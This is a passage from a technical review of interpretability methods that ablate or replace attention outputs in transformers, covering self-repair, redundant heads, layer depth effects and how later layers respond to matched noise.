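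Testing heads one at a time is another limitation, and it also affects measurements of the answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined conflicts between what an image shows and what the model knows from training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of heads together changed many answers, and for 85.5% of these, ablating any single head did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, so the problem varies between models. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that ablating a single head made little difference to the output scores for most samples, and then ablated 75% of the heads at a time.

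Even at the layer's output, small contributions can add up. If ten heads with low scores push the residual stream in the same direction, replacing all ten with zeros moves it ten times as far as replacing one. The score grows with the square of the distance, so the joint score is about a hundred times higher.

The natural check is to ablate the supposedly unimportant heads together and see whether the model still works. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this by zeroing heads, using its own measure of importance. Zeroing a large fraction of the low-scoring heads reduced accuracy at locating objects only slightly, much less than zeroing the same number of high-scoring heads. HEAL's redundant heads might pass such a test, but Qin and colleagues didn't run it.

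They also did not compare their selection with a random one. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) made this comparison in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, and the selection clearly mattered. They ablated heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time, chose the 32 with the largest effect on the log-probability of hallucinated words, and trained a small add-on that could change only those heads. On 200 test images, 10% of captions then contained a hallucinated object. With the same training on 32 random heads from the same layers, the figure was 40%, no better than the original model. The add-on also made captions much shorter, which accounts for part of the improvement.

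For HEAL, the equivalent control would exclude the same number of random heads in each layer and leave everything else unchanged. If POPE F1 stayed near 87.8, the noise scores would not have helped choose the heads. Testing whether the heads labeled "redundant" really are would require replacing all of their outputs with matched noise in the same run, running the later layers on the result, and comparing the rise in loss with the rise from replacing the same number of random heads.

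## Which layers tolerate having their attention disrupted

Replacing each layer's whole attention output with matched noise, one layer at a time, would show at which depths a model depends on attention, but there seems to be no published experiment that does this. Researchers have instead disrupted attention at different depths with random vectors, zeros, averages and altered attention weights. Many found that early attention matters more than late attention. This holds on several general benchmarks, but in one well-studied arithmetic task the decisive layers are in the middle, and reciting memorised text exactly also depends on late layers.

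### Randomising what later layers read

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, ran a model up to a chosen layer and then replaced the residual stream at every earlier token with a random vector. They left the current token's stream intact and ran the remaining layers as usual. To make each random vector, they either drew a new one and scaled it to the original's length or shuffled the original's coordinates. Shuffling is close to the single-vector recipe for matched noise, because it scrambles the direction while keeping the mean and variance of the coordinates exactly the same.

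Randomising the earlier tokens' residual streams after layer 10 destroys everything that attention in layers 11 and up could read from those tokens, including which words they were, whereas matched noise overwrites only one layer's attention output. If the model still answers correctly, the current token's stream already contained the necessary information by layer 10. A wrong answer doesn't identify which later layer would have used the missing information.

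On 194 questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", three 32-layer models answered about as well as usual when the randomising came after roughly layers 20 to 25. They tolerated freezing, a milder intervention, after about layer 15. Freezing copies the earlier tokens' stream from one layer to all later ones, so the current token can still attend to those tokens, but only in a partly processed form. A related test replaced the stream at "Italy" with the stream at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came early, but still answered "Rome" if it came in the last third of the layers.

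Disrupting attention hurt performance more on other tasks. The table shows the depth from which attention could be disrupted while each model still performed about as well as usual. "Skipping attention" means leaving out the attention block in every layer from that depth on, which is equivalent to setting those blocks' outputs to zero.

| Task and model | Freezing | Random or shuffled vectors | Skipping attention |
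|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit arithmetic, Llemma-7B | Layer 16 | Last 10% of layers | Never |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama2-7B | Layers 18–20 | Layers 25–27 | Layer 27 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Yi-6B | Layer 25 | Never | Never |
| Questions about a paragraph, Mistral-7B | Layer 30 | Never | Never |

Random vectors substantially lowered the scores of Llama2 and Mistral on summarising news articles. A summary depends on many parts of the article, and the model may have to attend to them again for each new word, whereas naming a capital city depends on a single word of the prompt, which the model can fetch once.

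### Arithmetic and the middle layers

Llemma fell to chance on arithmetic no matter which layer the skipping of attention started from. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) reports a very different result for Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers. The model had to complete prompts such as "Calculate: 347+168 =" with a single token. Yan zeroed the attention outputs of every layer from a chosen one to the last, and counted only sums that the intact model solved. Accuracy was close to zero when the zeroing started at or before about layer 17, and at least 99.9% when it started just after.

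Attention in the upper half of the model was therefore unnecessary for these sums. Even when intact, Llemma solved only about 80% of two-number problems and 50% of three-number problems, so the older result may reflect a weakness of that model more than a property of arithmetic. Yan warns that the boundary could move or blur when an answer takes several tokens, because each new token may depend on information from earlier ones.

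Despite this result, matched noise could still do harm in the same layers, because noise in 15 layers would add 15 random vectors to the residual stream at the last token.

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) examined the lower half of the same model on sums of three numbers. The experiment replaced each token's residual stream after the first $k$ layers with an average over other prompts that had the same token at that position but different numbers elsewhere. This average preserves the token's identity and the general form of the task, but removes anything the token could have picked up about the other numbers. The model stayed accurate for $k$ up to 15, but its accuracy collapsed at 16.

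They then restricted attention in the remaining layers. The last token needed to attend to the other tokens only in the 16th and 17th layers, which agrees with Yan's boundary. In all later layers, it could attend only to itself and the start marker. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the intact model solved, but the figure fell to 71% for products and 31% for problems of the form $A - B + C$.

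The first 15 layers didn't need to move any information about the numbers from one token to another, which is the clearest counterexample to the idea that early attention matters more. But the model still needed some early attention. When Mamidanna and colleagues let each token attend only to itself in those layers, or copied the embeddings straight past them, the model soon lost its accuracy. Early attention evidently contributes something common to all prompts of this form.

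Matched-noise results in these layers should therefore depend heavily on the reference texts. Noise that matches the moments at each position across other sums with the same wording would preserve this shared contribution, while noise matched to general web text would lose most of it.

### A random direction in one layer

The closest work to a layer-by-layer noise test comes from biology. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers suppress one of its genes. An encoder turns each of 64 untreated cells into a vector. A transformer with eight attention layers then processes these vectors together, much as a language model processes tokens.

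Their score, the Pearson delta correlation, compares predicted with measured changes across 2,000 genes:

$$\mathrm{PDC}(p) = \operatorname{corr}\big(\hat{y}_p - \hat{y}_{\text{control}},\; y_p - y_{\text{control}}\big).$$

Here $y_p$ is the average measured activity of each gene after intervention $p$, $y_{\text{control}}$ is the same quantity in untreated cells, and the hats mark the model's predictions. A PDC of 1 means the predicted changes are exactly proportional to the measured ones, and 0 means the two are uncorrelated.

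One experiment projected every cell's vector in one layer's attention output onto a single random direction, then rescaled each result to its original length. The 64 vectors then all lay along one line and differed only in length and sign. Single-vector matched noise also roughly preserves length, but it would normally give each cell its own direction. A shared direction is more like one noise draw used at every position, which later layers cannot average away.

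When noise replaced the first layer's attention output, the model with the SE-600M encoder kept almost none of its score (between −4% and 4% in four cell lines), while the model with the Tahoe-x1 encoder kept between 33% and 52%. When noise replaced the attention output at any one of the seven later layers, both models kept at least 84% of their score, except that the Tahoe-x1 model kept 76% at the fourth layer in the K562 cell line.

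A control helps explain that exception. The researchers also reduced each output to its own main direction, the line that best fits the real vectors. At the first layer this preserved 96% to 103% of the score, so the choice of direction mattered a lot. At the fourth layer in K562 it preserved 75%, about the same as the random direction, so the loss there came from restricting the output to a single line, regardless of which line was used.

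Zeroing the first layer's output also brought the SE-600M model's score close to zero in the three cell lines for which Zhang and colleagues report it. In those cell lines, the Tahoe model lost only 33% to 40% of its score when the output was zeroed, compared with 48% to 62% when the output had a random direction. Both replacements remove nearly all the information about the suppressed gene, so the extra loss from a random direction looks like spoofing, the damage from inserting false information. To support this reading, the researchers gave one intervention another's direction, using pairs that the Tahoe model normally predicted well and whose real effects were dissimilar. In 66 of 73 pairs, the new prediction was closer to the measured effect of the intervention that had supplied the direction.

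Matched noise could mislead later layers in the same way, but it is unclear how far these numbers carry over to language models. The model they came from adds the same gene embedding to all 64 cells before the first attention layer, and a prompt has no close equivalent.

### Changing the attention weights

Another approach leaves the attention block running but fixes its attention weights. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) bypassed attention by making every token attend only to itself. This ablation is partial because the output contains nothing from other positions but still depends on the current token. They avoided zeroing because they argue that it changes the distribution of the residual stream and makes the model produce gibberish.

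Researchers bypassed the attention in one layer at a time in GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. To test memorisation, they gave GPT-Neo the first 150 tokens of passages it had memorised in training and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. For Pythia, the prompt and the continuation were 32 tokens each. Bypassing early layers nearly eliminated recitation but also reduced benchmark scores to chance. Bypassing a layer in the last quarter sharply reduced recitation but barely changed benchmark scores. Bypassing any single layer had less effect in larger models. Bypassing the whole last quarter at once reduced exact recitation to nearly zero, and lowered benchmark scores less than bypassing any other quarter did.

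Menta and colleagues conclude that late attention is mainly responsible for memorisation and early attention for generalisation and reasoning. Part of this contrast may come from how the two abilities were measured. An exact match requires 50 correct tokens in a row, so if a bypass left each token a 98% chance of being correct, only 36% of the passages would still match. A multiple-choice question requires only that the right option still scores higher than the others. Late attention clearly matters for exact recitation, but this experiment can't show that the model stores memorised text there.

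The collapse in early layers is also hard to interpret, because the bypass doesn't preserve the size of the output. Suppose that 100 tokens have value vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. A focused head gives 0.9 of its weight to one token and spreads the rest, while a diffuse head weights all tokens equally. Ignoring the output matrix, the lengths of their outputs are:

| Attention weights | Focused head | Diffuse head |
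|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| None (single-vector matched noise) | about 0.9 | about 0.1 |

A bypass makes the diffuse head's output ten times too long. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) reports that heads whose attention varies little between texts tend to be diffuse and are more common in earlier layers. If the same is true of GPT-Neo and Pythia, the bypass exaggerates the importance of early attention. The bypass also stops tokens from attending to the first position. Mamidanna and colleagues found that this alone severely damaged Llama-3's performance, so they let tokens attend to the first position in all their experiments.

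Uniform attention gives every token the same weight, so a head still averages information from other positions but no longer selects among them. Kendiukhov tried this in Geneformer, a model of single-cell gene activity, on the five and then the ten heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation. The score for predicting which genes respond to an intervention was 0.704 with five heads changed and 0.703 with ten, compared with 0.704 in the intact model. Removing these heads' ability to select among positions therefore made no measurable difference to this score.

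In the same study, zeroing all 18 heads of layer 14 left the score at exactly its original value, and zeroing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 also changed nothing. These results may not mean that late layers are dispensable, because Kendiukhov had computed the intact score of 0.704 from the attention weights of layer 13. If the ablation runs used those weights too, nothing later in the model could have affected the score.

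In language models, the evidence on selection comes from networks that received further training or had altered attention from the start. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* fixed the heads with the least variable attention to their average pattern and continued training. At the same number of training tokens, the model predicted text better than one that had lost those heads. Fixing a random quarter of the heads instead, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the penalty, so depth alone doesn't determine which heads can do without selection.

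*Deconstructing Attention* (2025) trained models with altered attention from scratch. A model whose tokens could not exchange information performed near chance on most language-understanding tasks. A model with fixed attention patterns scored only about two percentage points lower at predicting a passage's last word than one whose patterns depended on the input. These models could learn to work around the altered attention during training, whereas matched noise tests how much an already trained model relies on its attention output.

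### How far the early-layer pattern holds

Pruning studies, which delete parts of a model to make it cheaper to run, generally support the early-layer pattern. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that early attention layers tend to score as more important in current models, and that late ones are pruned first. The paper cites results in which Mistral kept more than 60% accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, after up to 12 attention layers were removed. Removing four MLPs reduced its accuracy to less than 30%. The pruning method selected layers whose output was most similar to their input, so the attention result applies to a favourable selection rather than to any 12 layers.

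Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, compared depths more directly. They zeroed the attention outputs in the early, middle or late third of Falcon-H1-0.5B, a small model with 36 layers:

| Benchmark | Intact | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.8% | 27.8% | 44.1% | 55.3% |
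| ARC-Challenge (science) | 73.6% | 24.4% | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 51.2% | 44.2% | 41.2% | 49.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 40.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 26.0% |

Early attention mattered most for knowledge and science questions, while the middle third mattered slightly more for common sense and mathematics. The mathematics gap is only two of 50 GSM8K questions, too small a difference to rank the early and middle thirds with any confidence. Disrupting the late third lowered the mathematics score by 14 points and the knowledge score by 1.5. This suggests that written-out reasoning depends more on late attention than answering knowledge questions does, though samples of 50 to 100 questions are too small to be sure.

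Falcon also has a state-space component in every layer, which may reduce the damage. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were short relative to what the model can process, so the experiment can't show whether attention in late layers matters more in long documents.

Whether late layers seem important also depends on which token's prediction researchers measure. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports experiments that skipped whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics problems. When a layer in the second half was skipped only at earlier tokens, later tokens changed very little. When layers were skipped at every token, late layers were about as important for the predictions as early ones. An intervention restricted to earlier tokens, such as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's, therefore tends to make late layers seem unimportant.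 Skipping a whole layer also removes its MLP, so these experiments don't isolate attention.

Activation patching gives similar results about where the information is. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, gave five language models damaged prompts and restored the undamaged activations at selected positions. In early layers, restoring the damaged positions had the largest effect. In late layers, the effect was concentrated at the position that produces the answer. They also trained small attention-only models and ablated all eight heads of one layer at a time. Accuracy averaged across the layers stayed close to normal, but this average could hide one indispensable layer. In their ten-layer model, a complete failure when one layer was ablated would lower the average by only a tenth.

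Other whole-layer experiments found further exceptions. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the contributions of middle layers affected later layers more than removing those of the first and last layers. In *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), skipping early layers usually had the larger effect in models of protein sequences, but in ESM3, one of these models, skipping layers in the first half changed later layers relatively little.

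### What depth does to the size of the noise

Matched noise would add another complication, because it scales with the layer's output while the residual stream grows with depth. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each sublayer's contribution relative to the stream dropped around the middle of the model, most sharply for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. If the attention output is 30% as long as the stream in an early layer and 5% as long in a late one, matched noise is six times smaller relative to the stream in the late layer, and disturbs it 36 times less in squared distance. An early disturbance also passes through more layers, which can amplify it.

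Part of any early-layer effect may therefore reflect sensitivity to disturbance in general. The added-noise control keeps the real output, so running it at each depth would help measure that sensitivity.

Zeros can also distort the comparison between layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a small language model in which removing all but one of the identified parts of layer 3's attention output lowered the predicted token's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining part, a nearly constant "bias", essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because later layers rely on it to keep activations at their usual size. Layer 2 has a similar part, but keeping only that part lowered the probability below 0.001 in a harsher version of the test. Zeroing either layer's whole output would make both layers seem essential. Noise matched to moments from a dataset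 would keep the constant parts, so it should do much less damage in layer 3 than in layer 2.

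## What a small or a large effect can and cannot show

If replacing an attention output with matched noise barely changes the loss, the model predicted those texts almost as well without that output. The model may still have used the output in the intact run. With the output replaced, the same information may have reached the final prediction through other components, later components may have compensated for the missing output, or the texts may have contained few places where the output was useful.

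The last possibility, that the effect is concentrated on a few tokens, is the easiest to check, by looking at the loss token by token. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an attention head typically makes a substantial direct contribution to the right answer on only a small share of tokens, so they took many of their measurements on the 2% of tokens where that contribution was largest. If ablating a head raises the loss by 1 nat on 2% of tokens and leaves it unchanged on the rest, the average loss rises by only 0.02 nats.

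### How later components compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's top answer if it goes straight to the output matrix, with everything in between left as it was. The total effect is how much the score changes when the experimenter overwrites the output and lets the later layers respond. (Here the replacements were outputs from 15 other prompts.)

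For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because an ablation should also harm any later layer that relies on the output. To find out why, the researchers measured the direct effect of every later layer again during the ablated run. In one example, when they ablated the attention output of layer 18, the attention output of layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact run. Several later MLPs that had lowered the top answer's score in the intact run also lowered it less once the ablated attention layer had stopped raising it.

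In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model was trained without dropout, which researchers had previously guessed was the reason models learn such backups.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the right answer's score minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, but it wasn't a fixed percentage of the head's contribution. It varied greatly between tokens for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. An experimenter therefore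 can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by a constant.

Part of it needs no backup component at all. Just before the output matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Let this factor be $S$ in the intact run and $S'$ in the ablated run. For a head with no later component to respond to it, the change in the right answer's score is

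$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation shortens the stream enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the score falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution looks unnecessary only because everything else in the stream became 2% larger.

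Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. The stream became shorter on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% when they used the mean, and on 90.66% when they used resampled outputs. Matched noise would probably resemble resampling, because it has the right average length but lacks the real output's tendency to point the same way as the rest of the stream. Across many layers, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though the researchers treat this figure as a rough indication.

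### Backups and counterweights

A small ablation effect means different things for the two responses in the Chinchilla model. When a backup head takes over, the ablated layer was supplying the answer, so the ablation effect understates its role. If an MLP was already cancelling 70% of what the layer wrote, the layer's net contribution in the intact model was only 30% of its direct effect, and the ablation effect measures that contribution correctly.

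Ahmad and colleagues, who regard most self-repair as cancellation of this second kind, tested the idea by varying the strength of a signal gradually. Their models judged whether a statement was true or false, and one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these core neurons from its normal value (a dose $\lambda$ of $+1$) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite verdict ($-1$), and measured the contribution $E_r$ of other neurons and directions further on. It followed a straight line:

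$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component that switches on only when the signal disappears would have produced a bend rather than a straight line. In the part of GPT-2 small that completes "Mary and John" sentences, seven of the ten testable heads also followed a straight line.

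If the law holds, matched noise doesn't avoid this kind of compensation. Suppose a downstream neuron has $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. It contributes $-2$ in the intact run and $+1$ when the mean replaces the signal, a change of 3 in the answer's favour. Under matched noise the dose varies around 0, so the neuron's average contribution is also $+1$, though it can be far higher or lower on individual draws. This calculation is approximate for noise, because about a third of the draws fall outside the range from $-1$ to $+1$ where Ahmad and colleagues established the law.

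Cancellation is also common in models that have not been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against that of the layer before it, with an average cosine of about $-0.2$ and values as low as $-0.4$. Most of this opposition came from MLPs, which opposed attention outputs as well as the previous MLP's output. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern, which matters because many ablation studies use GPT-2.

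The researchers then rescaled one layer's contribution before the next layer received it. The next layer's output opposed the contribution more strongly when it was doubled and less strongly when it was shrunk, roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, some layers, especially early ones, began to add a vector in the direction of the missing contribution. A large attention output can therefore have little effect on the answer, because the next layer would have cancelled much of it.

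### Two layers with the same information

Suppose two attention layers, A and B, each write $+1$ in the same direction when the right answer is "yes" and $-1$ when it is "no". Later layers add the two values to get $s$ and assign "yes" a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-4s})$. In the intact model $s$ is $+2$ or $-2$, and the loss is almost zero. The average losses after an ablation, in nats, are:

| Replacement | Only A | Both A and B |
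|---|---|---|
| Mean (0) | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Matched noise | 0.43 | 2.37 |
| Resampled output | 0.35 | 2.35 |

(The noise and the resampled outputs for A and B are independent of each other.)

Mean-ablating A alone makes it seem useless, and by symmetry the same is true of B. Removing both reduces the model to chance performance. Each single result is correct, since the model can do without either layer when the other is intact, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model can do without both.

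Noise gives a different result for one layer because it adds interference as well as deleting A's signal. B still writes the right value, but the noise outweighs it on 16% of draws, and the model then gives the wrong answer. A redundant layer can therefore seem important when its output is replaced with noise but unimportant when it is replaced with the mean. Noise still isn't a reliable way to detect redundancy, because if B wrote $+3$ and $-3$ instead, noise in A would raise the loss by less than 0.01.

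McGrath and colleagues describe two toy models with output $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and $f$ is a later component's response to $x$. In the first, the later component is an eraser that always computes $f = -x$, so $y = 0$ for any $x$. In the second, it is a backup that computes $f = 0$ when $x = u$ and $f = u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to zero does not change $y$ in either model. If noise $\epsilon$ replaces $x$, the eraser still gives $y = 0$, but the backup gives $y = u + \epsilon$, because it supplies the missing value without removing the noise. A backup of this kind can completely hide the effect of replacing $x$ with a constant, but only partly hide the effect of replacing it with noise.

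Removing one component at a time can't show whether a component with a small effect is irrelevant or a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects in the intact model, so no score based on these can separate them. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and measure how much its effect grows. In the two-layer example, mean ablation of B has an effect of 0.02 while A is intact, but adds 0.67 to the effect of removing A. Ablating an irrelevant layer would have no effect in either case.

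This method scored about 0.94 at identifying the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The researchers also held the heads it found at their intact outputs, so that those heads could not respond to the removal of the main heads. The correct name's lead then dropped sharply, which shows that those heads had been compensating. In eight models from other families, adding the components the method selected improved circuits more than adding random ones did.

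Evidence from activation patching (replacing an activation with one from another run) supports the same conclusion. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined 185 runs in three language models for interactions between two sites. In 171 of them, patching both sites at once made the interaction over ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching one.

An interaction can also be small. The same study tested whether the effect of a head in GPT-2 small that copies the right name to the output depends on an earlier head that helps it choose the name. With the copying head's output held fixed, changing the earlier head altered the effect by a median of only 2.62% of its usual size, and a repeat on 24 new prompts also met the study's criteria. For that head, the effect measured in one state of the network was a good estimate of the effect in another. Running the joint test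 is worthwhile before assuming that an interaction is large or small.

### Damage from unfamiliar activations

A large effect may come partly from the noise itself. Later layers learned to process the vectors that occurred in training, and if the noise produces vectors unlike any of those, it would do some damage whatever the original output contained. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examines how much of an ablation's effect in an image model any disturbance of the same size at the same place would cause. For a language model, the control that keeps the real output and adds noise of the right size serves the same purpose.

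Unfamiliar combinations of values arise easily. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which the natural vectors of a class fill a ball of radius $r$. For example, if the radius is 1, the points $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$ are both inside the ball. Copying the second coordinate of the second point into the first gives $(0.9, 0.9)$, which has length 1.27 and lies outside the ball, even though both coordinates come from natural vectors. Enough swaps between different points are certain to produce such a case.

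Per-coordinate matched noise carries this mixing to its extreme, since it draws every coordinate separately. Whether full-covariance noise is better depends on how one measures strangeness. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)},$$

which counts a deviation as large if real outputs rarely vary in that direction. Take two coordinates with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but $D$ is 1.0 for the first and 4.5 for the second. The average of $D^2$ is 2 for real outputs and for full-covariance noise, and 10.5 for per-coordinate noise. In this example the measure clearly exposes the cheaper kind of noise.

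The average squared Mahalanobis distance can't distinguish full-covariance noise from the layer's real outputs. For any distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the average of $D^2$ is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d$, the number of coordinates, regardless of its shape. Passing this check shows only that the experimenter matched the mean and covariance correctly.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses this distance to warn about unnatural patches. It fits a mean and covariance to each component's normal activations and flags any patched activation with $D$ above 2. That threshold suits a single number, but in a head with 64 coordinates, $D$ is typically about 8 for ordinary outputs. If those outputs were roughly Gaussian, the formula as given would flag nearly all of them.

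The library labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference between the runs, and pernicious otherwise. This rule makes little sense for an ablation, which may rightly have a large effect when the model relies on the output. A small effect may depend on a backup component that the unusual activation switched on.

A better approach is to test how the model responds. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* started from real activations, two kinds of synthetic activations, and random points. The researchers moved each starting point towards a random activation and recorded how far the point could go before the activations at layer 11 had moved by a distance of 20, repeating this 1,000 times. Small changes to real activations affected layer 11 less than small changes to synthetic ones did. Two vectors can therefore look alike by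 simple statistics and still differ in how later layers respond to small disturbances around them.

A familiar vector can disrupt a model more than an unusual one. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, moving an activation towards a real target had a larger effect than moving it towards a Gaussian one. Later layers respond to familiar vectors in systematic ways, so a familiar vector that is wrong for the input can distort what they compute.

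An unfamiliar activation can also produce the expected answer by an unusual route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work on this problem. One group showed that an edit to part of an activation can succeed through a parallel pathway that is dormant in normal use, and another disputed how common this is. The paper adds a set of cases in which the researchers know whether an intervention gave a misleading result, so they can score methods for detecting the problem. It also mentions that a generative model trained on real activations can avoid some of the problem by moving altered activations back towards the natural range. Repairing matched noise this way would change the experiment, since the repaired vector would no longer be Gaussian, and if the repair depended on the current text, the ablation would no longer be total.

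### Direction and length

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) tested whether changing a vector's length or its direction does more damage. They made each change to the residual stream at every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, and both changes moved the vector the same distance. For example, to move a vector of length 20 by a distance of 5, they either multiplied it by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotated it by about 14 degrees in a random direction.

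| What changed | Rise in loss, distance 1 | Rise in loss, distance 5 | Grammar accuracy, distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.009 | 0.700 | 69.1% |
| Direction | 0.368 | 3.757 | 87.9% |

(The grammar test measures how often the model prefers "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs". The intact model scores 89.5%.)

The change of direction raised the loss about 43 times as much at the smaller distance, but it hardly affected the choice between singular and plural verbs. At a distance of 5, the model predicted ordinary text very poorly but still picked the grammatical sentence nearly as often as before. A large rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost any particular ability. This is a reason to measure the ability in question as well as the loss when using matched noise, which mainly scrambles direction.

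When the researchers restored the intact attention outputs during the disturbed run, 28.4% of the damage from changed direction disappeared, compared with 15.2% of the damage from changed length. Some of the loss therefore came from errors in later attention. A noisy attention output could cause the same indirect harm by disturbing the queries and keys of later heads.

These results don't hold for transformers in general. In OPT-1.3B, which like Pythia uses LayerNorm, changing direction again raised the loss far more than changing length did. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, changing length raised the loss about five times as much as changing direction at small distances. The normalisation method may explain the difference, but three model families are too few to establish this. Measuring both kinds of change in the model under study is safer than assuming that length doesn't affect its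 later layers.

### Noise that a model can report

Later layers can also respond to the presence of noise itself. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. The researchers showed a model two sentences, added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the attention and MLP outputs at the tokens of one of them, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. With strong enough noise, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%.

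A model might pick the noisy sentence whatever the question is. To rule this out, the researchers added noise to one of two sentences and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model had a range of noise levels at which it could locate the noise and still answer at least 95% of these questions correctly. The range was a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.10 to 0.22 for Qwen3-32B. For most models, the researchers also ruled out the explanation that the noise merely made the sentence less probable.

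In another test, the models were given one sentence and had to answer whether it had been disturbed. No model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time when the sentence was undisturbed, but most did so at least 95.9% of the time at the top of their noise ranges. Training checkpoints of Olmo-3.1-32B show that it could already locate the noise more often than chance after pretraining, before instruction tuning.

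These experiments added noise to the real outputs, usually in every layer, at a strength chosen by trial. Nobody seems to have asked models about matched noise that replaces a single attention output. Still, the results on the easy questions show that a model can perform one task perfectly while noise in its activations determines its answer to another. Matched noise that leaves a task score unchanged may therefore still have altered much of what later layers computed.

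The results also weaken the idea that noise is a neutral replacement. Some later computation in these models distinguishes noisy activations from clean ones, and the difference affects the output. It is unknown whether this adds to the damage on ordinary text. One could test this by running the added-noise control and checking whether predictions shift in the same way across noise draws. A consistent shift would suggest that the model is responding to the presence of noise, since errors caused by a random false signal should vary with the draw.

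### Needing an output without knowing what it contains

Even when the damage comes entirely from deletion, the effect shows only that the model's performance depended on something in the output. This could be a fact, information about the format of the answer, or a signal that other components use in their own computations.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that strong evidence that a component is needed may not identify what information it carries. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions that required adding or subtracting clock times. Zeroing five selected attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with 0.486 for the most affected other type of question. Simple classifiers could identify the type of question from the selected heads' outputs. Restoring the leading head's original output at the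 prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%.

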